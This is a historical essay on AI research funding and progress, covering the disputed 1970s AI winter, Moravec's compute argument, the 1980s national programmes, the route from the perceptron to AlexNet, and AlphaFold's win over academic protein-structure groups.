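Haigh argues that the first AI winter, often dated from 1974 to 1980, never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded an independent AI association in 1979.

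These figures show that interest in AI did not collapse. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because joining a society is cheap and many members worked in other fields. If a laboratory's budget stays the same while its staff triples, each researcher has a third as much to spend. Haigh also accepts that the famous laboratories, which had the most expensive computers, may have suffered.

### Thirty years at one million instructions a second

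Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought tight budgets had held AI back by limiting its computing power. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he claims that AI programs ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) from the 1960s until about 1990. Computing became far cheaper over this period, but researchers had to use ever cheaper machines.

| Period | Price of a typical AI computer | Its speed | Speed that $10 million could buy at the same rate |
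|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | 1 MIPS | 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | 1 MIPS | 10 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 100 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS | 1,000 MIPS |

The first two columns of figures are Moravec's prices and speeds, and the last is calculated from them. By the late 1980s, AI programs were running on about a thousandth of the computing power that a 1960s budget for one machine would have bought. Moravec also says that the power available at a given price doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, which implies an increase by a factor of about 7,000 from 1965 to 1988. The lower factor of about 1,000 is safer, because Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, puts the supercomputers of 1990 at a billion calculations a second, or roughly 1,000 MIPS.

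AI researchers' computers got faster quickly after 1990. They reached several hundred MIPS by 1997 and were doubling in speed every year, so they would have reached 1,000 MIPS around the end of the decade. A laboratory with its own supercomputer in 1990 would thus have been almost ten years ahead in computing power. That is an upper limit on the delay, since it assumes that only computing power held the work back.

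Moravec is roughly right that computers in AI laboratories hardly got faster, though there were some gains. In 1976 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec, expected a new machine, the KL-10, to do a vision calculation in a fifth of the time. But a programmer commenting on *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) remembers that over the next ten years machines got cheaper, not faster, and that good workstations only got back to the KL-10's speed for AI work. That is one person's memory, but it fits Moravec's account.

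Moravec's explanation that AI lacked the money for better machines is weaker. In the 1960s, a $10 million machine would have cost about 13 years of Project MAC's spending on AI, so MIT's researchers depended on shared computers. But AI had much more money in the 1980s. Moravec claimed in Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Yet American federal agencies spent $106 million on AI in 1984 and $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. A tenth of the 1988 spending would have bought two $10 million machines.

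Researchers chose to spend the money in other ways, partly because many of them did not think computing power was the problem. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"*, his 1976 notes on an essay by Moravec, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. Moravec complained in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that an attitude among AI researchers had led them to use weaker computers than they had to.

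The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if speed mattered so much, funders should not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of laboratories would make each a hundred times more powerful, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. The cost formula gives the same figure with a doubling time of one year. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%, and he doubted that ten researchers could do enough trial and error to replace a thousand. The Douglas and Verstyuk model is even less favourable to the idea, since output falls to about 2.5% of its former level with the same total compute and a hundredth of the researchers.

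### What faster computers could have done

How much the missing power mattered depends on the task. Moravec estimated what different kinds of computer vision needed:

| Vision task | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Following a white line | 1 MIPS |
| Tracking complex grey patches, as early self-driving vans did | 10 MIPS |
| Following ordinary roads | 100 MIPS |
| Rough awareness of surroundings in three dimensions | 1,000 MIPS |
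| Finding objects in clutter | 10,000 MIPS |

By these figures, a $10 million computer in the early 1980s would have been fast enough to guide a vehicle along roads, over ten years before Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles made long trips with about 100 MIPS. A laboratory would still have needed the right program and a way to connect a supercomputer to a moving car.

McCarthy pointed out that a slow computer can still test a method. He calculated from Moravec's own estimates that a program could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, someone should have been able to show it on a single picture. This is a good argument that hardware alone did not stop researchers from proving that a method worked. It is less persuasive about finding the method, because a researcher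 who waits two days for each result can try only a few ideas a month. Programs that learn from thousands of examples would not have been feasible.

The low computing power therefore probably delayed robotics and vision by some years, but by less than the ten-year limit. It would have made little difference to programs that relied on hand-written knowledge, and many AI researchers had chosen to work on those.

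### Three programmes, three sets of targets

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The United States and Britain both responded within about a year, partly because they feared falling behind.

| Programme | Years | Money | Main targets in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | About ¥54 billion, or some $400 million | Parallel computers for logical reasoning, with programs that could handle language and expert knowledge |
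| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machines that could see, understand speech and reason, with three military applications |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | About £350 million, of which £200 million came from the government | Knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers, alongside chips and software engineering |

These sums are not directly comparable, because all three programmes also paid for computer hardware and other work outside AI.

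The Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". To answer a question, the computer searches for facts that satisfy the rules. The Japanese team hoped to run many parts of this search at once on special processors, and wanted the machine to make 100 million to a billion logical inferences, or steps in the search, every second.

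By 1992 the project had built parallel machines with up to several hundred processors and had reached roughly the lower end of its speed target. Its software included experimental programs for legal reasoning and a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra. But the project had no system that could converse freely or reason across many subjects, and companies had little use for the machines. The ministry eventually gave the software away.

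DARPA's American programme was broader. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes its goal as a machine that could carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA chose three applications to push the research forward: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

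The land vehicle had to find its way by computer vision and choose its own route. DARPA planned for speeds of up to 60 km/h, but by 1987 the vehicle could follow a clear, straight road at up to about 20 km/h and had crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at walking pace. DARPA then wound the project down. The pilot's assistant could plan and give advice in a simulator but did not enter service in combat aircraft. The Navy work was more practical and produced a tool that helped the Pacific Fleet's staff decide which ships to reassign.

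Strategic Computing did much better in speech recognition, where it paid for work that led to Sphinx.

Alvey funded many joint projects between British companies and universities rather than one machine. The companies paid half of their own costs, and knowledge-based systems received only a small part of the money. Official evaluators later judged that the research had mostly gone well but had not made the British computer industry more competitive. The programme brought new money to the AI departments that had been short of it since Lighthill's report.

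### Why the targets were out of reach

Investments in special hardware went wrong for much the same reason everywhere. If ordinary computers double in power every 18 months, they become about ten times faster during the five years it takes to design a special machine and write software for it. A special machine therefore needs much more than a tenfold advantage at the start to be worth building. Moravec recalled that hardware for robot vision usually took about five years to become usable, and that by then an ordinary computer could do the same work for less.

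He had direct experience of this with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that DARPA had supported and supplied to a few AI laboratories. In 1992 he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a version with 4,096 processors. The processors lost so much time passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk. He said that other users had similar trouble, and that AI laboratories hardly used these machines. A few programs suited to the machine's grid of processors ran very well.

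The same thing happened in the market. Several companies sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI, and Strategic Computing helped attract investors to them. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun soon undercut these machines, and the LISP machine industry collapsed.

DARPA's target of ten billion instructions a second was 10,000 times the speed of the computers that AI laboratories had in 1983. At one doubling every 18 months, ordinary machines would become about a hundred times faster in ten years. To meet the target, parallel designs had to provide the remaining factor of a hundred, and programmers had to learn to use them at the same time.

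Even with faster computers, researchers would have needed methods that nobody had yet developed. The land vehicle's vision software could not reliably tell a road from its surroundings when shadows or the weather changed. In 1987 a much smaller group under Ernst Dickmanns in Munich had a van drive itself at over 90 km/h on an empty motorway, using a few microprocessors. Its software examined only small parts of each image and used a model of the road to predict where the edges should be. A motorway is easier to drive on than the American test site, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it suggests that a better method could substitute for a lot of computing power.

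Expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists, had a different problem. Some worked well in narrow fields, such as deciding which parts a computer order needed, but McCarthy called them brittle because a small change in practice could make their rules useless. They had no common sense to fall back on, and adding rules by hand was slow.

Deadlines made it harder to fill these gaps. The National Research Council notes that the Apollo programme could set dates because the basic science already existed, while Strategic Computing needed new science by a fixed date. The land vehicle's builders also had to prepare for public demonstrations, which gave them a reason to refine their current method for a familiar road rather than test a better one. Roland and Shiman particularly emphasise DARPA's failure to connect the parts of the programme, since the vehicle depended on vision software,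 which in turn depended on computers that were not ready.

Deadlines were not always harmful. Regular tests helped the speech researchers in the same programme, but they already had a statistical method they could keep improving, while researchers in vision and reasoning had no comparable method.

### What the money left behind

Defenders of these programmes point to the people and equipment the money paid for. Strategic Computing funded graduate students, computer networks and facilities where university researchers could have their own chips made. Judging by the National Research Council's totals with and without the programme, it contributed about $435 million of the $1.05 billion that American federal agencies spent on AI between 1984 and 1988. DARPA did not cut its basic AI research to pay for this. Its spending on that research rose from about $22 million to $44 million in 1987, then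 fell to $36 million. But about 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors, so not all of it trained new researchers.

The best-known claim of a financial return concerns DART, a planning tool that the American military used to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former head of DARPA said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. The National Research Council repeats the claim without giving a figure for the savings. DARPA spent about $735 million on AI from 1984 to 1988, so DART would have had to save at least that much to repay those five years alone. DARPA also had an obvious interest in the claim. DART may well have been valuable, but its value is evidence of a return on decades of planning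 research, including SRI's work in the 1960s and 1970s. It is little evidence of whether the increased funding of the 1980s led to DART being built sooner.

Haigh calls the years after the boom the real AI winter, and in a later column in Communications of the ACM he describes a two-decade slump. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Companies still kept using AI, often inside larger products. AI-related American patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because patent rules changed.

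The new money probably helped speech recognition most. DARPA's absence had already delayed a system like Sphinx by an estimated three to six years, and without the programmes of the 1980s the delay would have been longer, perhaps by two to four years. The gain for self-driving vehicles was probably smaller, at most a few years, because Dickmanns's group was making faster progress with much less money. In general reasoning and conversation, the extra billion dollars led to no comparable milestone. Doubling the budget would probably not have changed that, because the three programmes already had more money than they could usefully spend on scaling up the methods they had.

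## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet

The government programmes of the 1980s spent much of their AI money on software that followed hand-written rules. Neural networks, a rival approach, learn from examples. Their best-known milestone came in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The US Navy had begun funding neural networks more than fifty years earlier, and a common explanation for the long wait is that funders gave the field too little money.

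A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. The total determines the signal it sends to the next layer. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and changes the weights a little each time to reduce the error.

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. The contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested each program on new ones. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%, so the other methods seemed to have stopped improving.

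### The Navy, the perceptron and the 1969 book

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). At a press event in July 1958, he showed a simulated version that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and it was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

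The perceptron itself was much more limited. It measured how similar two shapes were by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to a new place (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

The perceptron also had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could not do some very simple tasks. For example, its output unit could not learn to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and stay off otherwise. Suppose the inputs, each 0 or 1, have weights a and b, and the unit switches on when the weighted total exceeds a threshold t. For the unit to switch on when only one input is 1, a and b must each exceed t. For it to stay off when both inputs are 1, a + b must not exceed t. It must also stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. No weights can meet all these conditions, because if a and b both exceed t, their sum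 exceeds 2t, which is at least t. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by keeping the output off when both inputs are 1, but nobody in the field had a reliable way to train the weights leading into such units.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what single-layer networks could and could not do. They wrote it partly because they thought funders were wasting money on practical uses of these networks. Papert later retold the episode as a fable in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, where two sisters, one natural and one artificial, compete for the riches of Lord DARPA, and the artificial sister's followers use the book as their weapon. Minsky claimed that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers.

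The dates do not fit the idea that the book caused the cuts. A 1961 review of the field had already described the single-layer problem, and Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford failed to find a reliable way to train two layers and turned to applying its methods to antennas and signal filters. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, then built the robot Shakey. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

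This does not entirely clear Minsky and Papert. Many of their criticisms circulated for years before 1969, and early researchers confirmed to Olazaran that these had affected the field by the mid-1960s.

It is also unclear how much money Rosenblatt lost. Denicoff remembered ONR having $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. But a Cornell colleague said at a 1971 memorial that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment. The larger figure may include funding for his other work, on memory in rats and on astronomy.

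Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's ONR funding, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless at the time. He and Denicoff had reason to defend their office's decisions, but the technical record supports them. The field needed a way to train several layers, and the eventual answer was back-propagation, a piece of mathematics that cost very little. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates its first version to 1963, though it caught on only after researchers reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. Paying a few more mathematicians to study multilayer networks might have produced this method, but building a bigger perceptron would not have.

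Olazaran argues that the controversy ended for social reasons. DARPA had chosen rule-based AI, and people took proofs about single-layer networks to apply to all neural networks. He is right that this inference was mistaken, but his own account of Widrow's group shows that researchers also left because they could not train deeper networks. The military also funded both sides at the start. According to Communications of the ACM, ONR and the Air Force supported Minsky's early work too.

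### The lean years and CIFAR

Hinton began his doctorate in the 1970s, when few people wanted to work on neural networks. Toronto Life reports that his adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time. He had difficulty getting funding in Britain, according to the encyclopedia article *Geoffrey Hinton*, and moved to the United States. He disliked that the Defense Department paid for most AI research there, and in 1987 he went to Canada with the support of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). His shortage of money was therefore partly his own choice. He did have some American support, since he later said in a talk for the National Science Foundation that it had once funded him.

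Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks through the same period. In a video that CIFAR (2025) made with the three of them, the speakers recall that their approach was unpopular and that everybody told them it was wrong. Their recollections are good evidence that their work was out of fashion, but don't show how much funding they went without.

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It had about $10 million over ten years, mostly from taxpayers. Split evenly among the roughly 15 people who asked for it, the money would have come to about $67,000 each per year, enough for a student or two but not a laboratory.

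Much of the programme's value came from bringing people together. Its members met regularly to exchange ideas across computer science, neuroscience and other subjects. A week-long summer school began in Toronto in 2005 with 28 students, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008 and 2014, so members could plan well beyond a normal three-year grant.

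Members of CIFAR's NCAP programme give CIFAR a lot of credit, mainly for creating a community. The blog post *Via Instapundit and Wired* (2014) quotes a Wired profile of Hinton as claiming that the speech and vision systems of large internet companies "came sooner because of the NCAP". The claim is plausible, but the quotation gives no indication of how much sooner they came.

AlexNet did not need one of the programme's best-known technical ideas. The University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006) lists the lectures from the 2006 summer school, where Hinton taught ways for a network to learn useful features before it was given labels. This work helped revive interest in deep networks, which have many layers. But AlexNet learned from labelled photographs by ordinary back-propagation. CIFAR probably contributed more to AlexNet by helping to keep Hinton's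 group and others working on deep networks until the data and hardware were available.

### Paying for ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, in her first year as an assistant professor there. She organised it around WordNet, a database of over 145,000 English words that another Princeton group had spent decades building. In a conversation transcribed in flyingpenguin's blog post *"Audacity" of AI Researcher Immorality*, she tells Hinton that a mentor begged her not to do it, fearing that she would not get tenure. She found no collaborators in machine learning and, she says, no funding. But Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* describes how Kai Li, a senior professor of computer architecture, championed the project.

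Pictures were easy to find on the web, but someone had to check that each one matched its label. Li's group divided the work into yes-or-no questions and paid tens of thousands of people to answer them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. By 2009 the group had checked about three million images in over 5,000 categories, and the full collection grew to about 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

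The online workers made this affordable for an assistant professor, though a large funder could have paid for it without them. Suppose the group had to check ten times as many images as the 1.2 million in the contest's training set, and five people spent two seconds on each. That comes to about 33,000 hours, or $330,000 at $10 an hour. These are guesses, but even several times that sum would have been small for DARPA or a technology company. As with translated text in the 1970s, funders had the money, but few people thought the data were worth buying.

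### AlexNet's hardware and the Swiss results

Training one AlexNet took five or six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each. That is 10 to 12 GPU-days, less than a hundredth of the estimate for AlphaGo. The winning entry took much more time because it averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full 15 million images. But a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

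Graphics cards were cheap because millions of people bought them to play computer games, and no AI funder had to pay for designing the chips. Games require the same simple calculation to be done on many parts of a picture at once, and training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that can run in parallel.

Dan Ciresan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had already taken advantage of this. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), they trained plain networks of several layers with back-propagation, which they called an ancient algorithm. Their error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits was 0.35%, lower than any earlier result, including those from more complicated methods. Training on graphics cards was over 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor. *Handwritten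 Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) lowered the error rate to 0.31% by combining several networks.

In 2011 the group also used convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, to win contests in recognising Chinese characters and German traffic signs. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so unlike Rosenblatt's perceptron, it can detect a shape wherever the shape appears.

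Ciresan and colleagues suggested that faster hardware might matter more than better algorithms. That seems right for handwritten digits, because researchers had had the 60,000 training examples since 1998 and back-propagation for even longer, and lacked only the graphics card. Recognising 1,000 kinds of object in photographs was much harder, and for that researchers had also lacked a large labelled dataset. AlexNet's designers expected further improvement simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

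### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Deep neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1982 and had trained them with back-propagation by 1989. But ordinary processors suit neural networks badly because they carry out instructions largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory.

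Several groups built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. The machines were short-lived because there were no consumer sales to help cover the cost of new chips. Software was also a problem, since LISP and Prolog were designed to make logical rules convenient and were awkward for networks. Good software for deep networks only began to appear in the 2000s.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that convenient hardware can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, as happened after AlexNet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware and can prepare methods for machines that are not yet widely available. Some did so with neural networks. Hooker cites work from 2004 on running them on graphics cards, before Nvidia made its cards much easier to program for purposes other than graphics.

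A rich laboratory could also have made up for unsuitable hardware, to some extent, by buying more of it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. Cheap GPUs made such work possible for a university, but Google had enough computing power to do it without them.

The Swiss measurements allow a rough estimate of how early a wealthy funder could have paid to train AlexNet on ordinary processors. If a graphics card is about 50 times as fast as a processor, two cards do the work of 100 processors. At an assumed $500 per computer, 100 computers would have cost $50,000 in 2010. The table extends this estimate to earlier years at two rates. The slower rate is Epoch AI's figure for GPUs, and the faster is the low end of the range Ciresan and colleagues gave for computing in general.

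| Year | Cost if prices halved every 2.5 years | Cost if prices fell 100-fold per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2000 | $800,000 | $5 million |
| 1990 | $13 million | $500 million |
| 1970 | $3.3 billion | $5 trillion |

These sums would buy enough computers to train one network in about a week. They are probably too low, because large groups of processors lose time exchanging data, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. Still, a company like IBM, which probably spent over $10 million on Deep Blue, could have afforded the cost in 2000. In 1970, no research budget could have covered it. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that even special circuits for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon in the early decades.

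### The earliest plausible date

| What AlexNet used | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by back-propagation | 1989 |
| Search engines that could find enough pictures | Early 2000s |
| Mechanical Turk | 2005 |
| Graphics cards that were easy to program for other uses | 2007 |
| ImageNet's labelled photographs | 2009, with the first contest in 2010 |
| GTX 580 cards with enough memory | 2010–11 |
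| Dropout | 2012 |

Dropout was the last of AlexNet's ingredients to become available. It switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. AlexNet would have made more mistakes without dropout, but it won the 2012 ImageNet competition by nearly eleven percentage points, so a weaker network could probably still have won.

The remaining requirements, the photographs and the graphics cards, became available at almost the same time. With the budgets researchers actually had, a similar network might have won the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, one or two years before AlexNet did. The long wait since the 1980s is therefore not evidence that AlexNet could have been built much earlier.

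A modest grant for labelled images could have brought the date forward further. If someone had started a collection like ImageNet when Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, it could have been ready by 2007. Researchers could then have trained a smaller network, or spread a large one over more graphics cards, and perhaps reached AlexNet's result in 2008 or 2009.

The earliest a team with a large budget could have matched AlexNet is probably around 2003. By then the processors would have cost roughly $350,000 to $1.3 million, and hired staff could have checked the pictures. Salaries and failed experiments would have pushed the total to several million dollars. The obstacle was finding a funder willing to spend that much on an approach most experts had rejected, without knowing which network would work.

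### What small, patient funding could change

CIFAR's programme is a good example of how a small amount of steady money can keep people in an unpopular field and help them train students. It cost about 1% as much as DARPA's Strategic Computing over a similar length of time. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of Hinton's university post and other grants.

The Swiss group's work also limits how much credit CIFAR can take for the date, because the group was outside the programme and by 2011 had fast convolutional networks that were winning contests. If Hinton's group had given up in 2004, the Swiss group or another would probably have applied such a network to ImageNet within a year or two of 2012. The delay could have been longer if CIFAR's meetings and students also encouraged those other groups, so an estimate of zero to three years seems reasonable.

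A small grant might also have sped up Li's project. She began in 2007 and had a usable collection two years later, so funding at the start might have saved about a year. An earlier start would have saved more time, but someone would have had to propose the project and find a funder who disagreed with the field's view that better algorithms mattered more than data.

Patient funding on this scale could not have made the hardware cheap. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million, three to eight times CIFAR's entire ten-year budget. Large companies could have paid that, but they took little interest in neural networks until the results were hard to ignore. After AlexNet's win, Google gave Hinton's group $600,000 and, as the University of Toronto announced, soon bought the company he had formed with his two students.

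## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold and the academic groups

Small groups that most funders ignored helped neural networks recover. In protein structure prediction, by contrast, governments supported research for decades, and then a company new to the field overtook the groups they had funded.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In his 1972 Nobel speech, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's genetic sequence should fully determine its shape (Fortune, 2020). If he was right, a program could in principle predict the shape from the sequence, saving the months or years it can take to measure one shape in a laboratory.

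### The contests of 2018 and 2020

Since 1994 researchers have tested their structure prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published. Independent assessors, who aren't told which group made each prediction, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues counted 98 groups from 21 countries in the 2018 contest, CASP13.

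The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the percentages are 40%, 65%, 85% and 98%, the score is 72. Random predictions score between 20 and 30. A score above 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and one above 90 means nearly all the details are right too.

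Scores on the hardest proteins barely changed for about ten years before 2012. They began to rise when researchers learned to use evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes as well, so a program can compare the sequences of related proteins and infer that positions that change together are in contact. For many years only about 20% of the contacts predicted this way were correct. The best group reached 47% in 2016 with better statistics and 70% in 2018 with deep neural networks.

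DeepMind began working on protein structure prediction in 2016, when the company's head, Demis Hassabis, suggested the problem to David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team. Its program, AlphaFold, came first at the CASP13 contest on proteins unlike any with a known shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered his own program, calculated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold's improvement over the previous contest's best result was about 1.8 times the recent average improvement. The second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had improved by about the average amount.

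DeepMind's redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, won CASP14 in 2020 by a much wider margin than the original AlphaFold had won by in 2018. Its median score was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, compared with about a third in 2018. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, though AlphaFold 2 did not predict how several proteins fit together or how a protein moves as it folds.

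### Why the academic groups fell behind

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result an indictment of academic science. DeepMind had about ten researchers on the problem, while universities had dozens of groups and probably a few hundred people. He blamed slow sharing above all. Groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years.

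AlQuraishi's best example involves two academic groups. Jinbo Xu had found that a network could predict the distances between amino acids, which are more informative than a list of contacts. Zhang still used contacts but had much better software for turning them into a shape. AlQuraishi thought the two methods combined might have rivalled AlphaFold, but neither group had both, whereas DeepMind's researchers could exchange results whenever they liked.

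He also pointed out that university laboratories had almost no well-paid software engineers, who are important for training large networks. He guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from engineering and half from simple ideas, but he thought the team would probably not have found those ideas without being able to try many designs quickly. Halfway through the contest, DeepMind discovered that it could drop its complicated procedure for assembling a protein from fragments, because gradually adjusting the whole shape to fit the predicted distances worked just as well.

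The criticism of secrecy is only partly convincing. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that several groups predicted contacts with similar precision by 2018, so the most important advance had spread despite the rivalry. The groups also made rapid progress after 2012 under the same two-year cycle, which suggests that the earlier stagnation had more to do with a lack of methods and sequences. As in speech recognition, regular tests helped little until researchers had a method they could keep improving.

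DeepMind was also less of an outsider than it seemed. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues), which describes the 2018 system, lists 19 authors, including David Jones, an academic who had led work on one of the first successful contact-prediction programs.

After CASP14, AlQuraishi put more weight on DeepMind's particular researchers and how it organised them. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he notes that they had few administrative duties and stayed in the same job for years, whereas universities constantly lose trained students and postdoctoral researchers. Eighteen people shared first authorship of the team's CASP14 abstract. Academics can rarely work like that, because their careers depend on individual credit. These differences seem to explain the CASP14 result, which required several difficult components to work together, better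 than secrecy does.

### What AlphaFold 2 combined

Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of positions changed together. AlphaFold 2 worked directly with the sequences and used attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to give more weight to the useful ones. It also kept a table of information about every pair of amino acids and updated the entries in groups of three, since the distances among them have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, A cannot be more than 10 from C.

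The last part of the network turned this information into positions in space. DeepMind trained all the parts together to reduce the error in the final shape. The network refined its answer by taking its output as input several times.

Academics had tried simpler versions of several of these ideas. AlQuraishi and another group had each built programs that learned directly from the final shape, but these used little or no evolutionary information and did poorly. His group had also spent two years on networks suited to objects that can rotate in space, similar to one of AlphaFold 2's components. He says the computing requirements slowed this work.

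Compute therefore mattered, though the final training was cheap. Jumper and colleagues used 128 TPU cores for about a week, then for four more days. At an assumed $1 per core-hour, one run would cost about $34,000, less than the estimate for AlphaGo. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. DeepMind trained five final models and at least one preliminary model, which might bring the total cost to $200,000.

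The paper has 34 authors. If an average of 20 people worked on AlphaFold for four years at $200,000 a year each, employing them would have cost $16 million. Even if trial runs used fifty times as much compute as the final models, they would have cost less than the staff. A university group could have paid for one training run, but not for hundreds of experiments and the engineers to run them. DeepMind's main contribution was therefore a large team that could work on one problem for four years, with enough compute to test its ideas.

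### What public money had already bought

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists set up in 1971. Governments and charities paid for most of the experiments that produced those structures. *Impact*, from the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, cites a 2017 analysis that put the cost of replicating the archive's contents at $12 billion. The current estimate is over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures.

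These estimates come from an organisation with an interest in a high number. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a lower cost of about $70,000 per structure, which would reduce the 2017 total to roughly $8 billion. Both figures estimate the cost of repeating the work with modern methods, not what funders spent. Even so, the data would have cost about 500 to 750 times as much as DeepMind's team.

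As with the Canadian parliament's translations, funders paid for these structures for reasons other than AI. No AI laboratory could have justified buying them. CASP also had public support, including a grant from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences. CASP gave DeepMind a clear target and a test that outsiders trusted.

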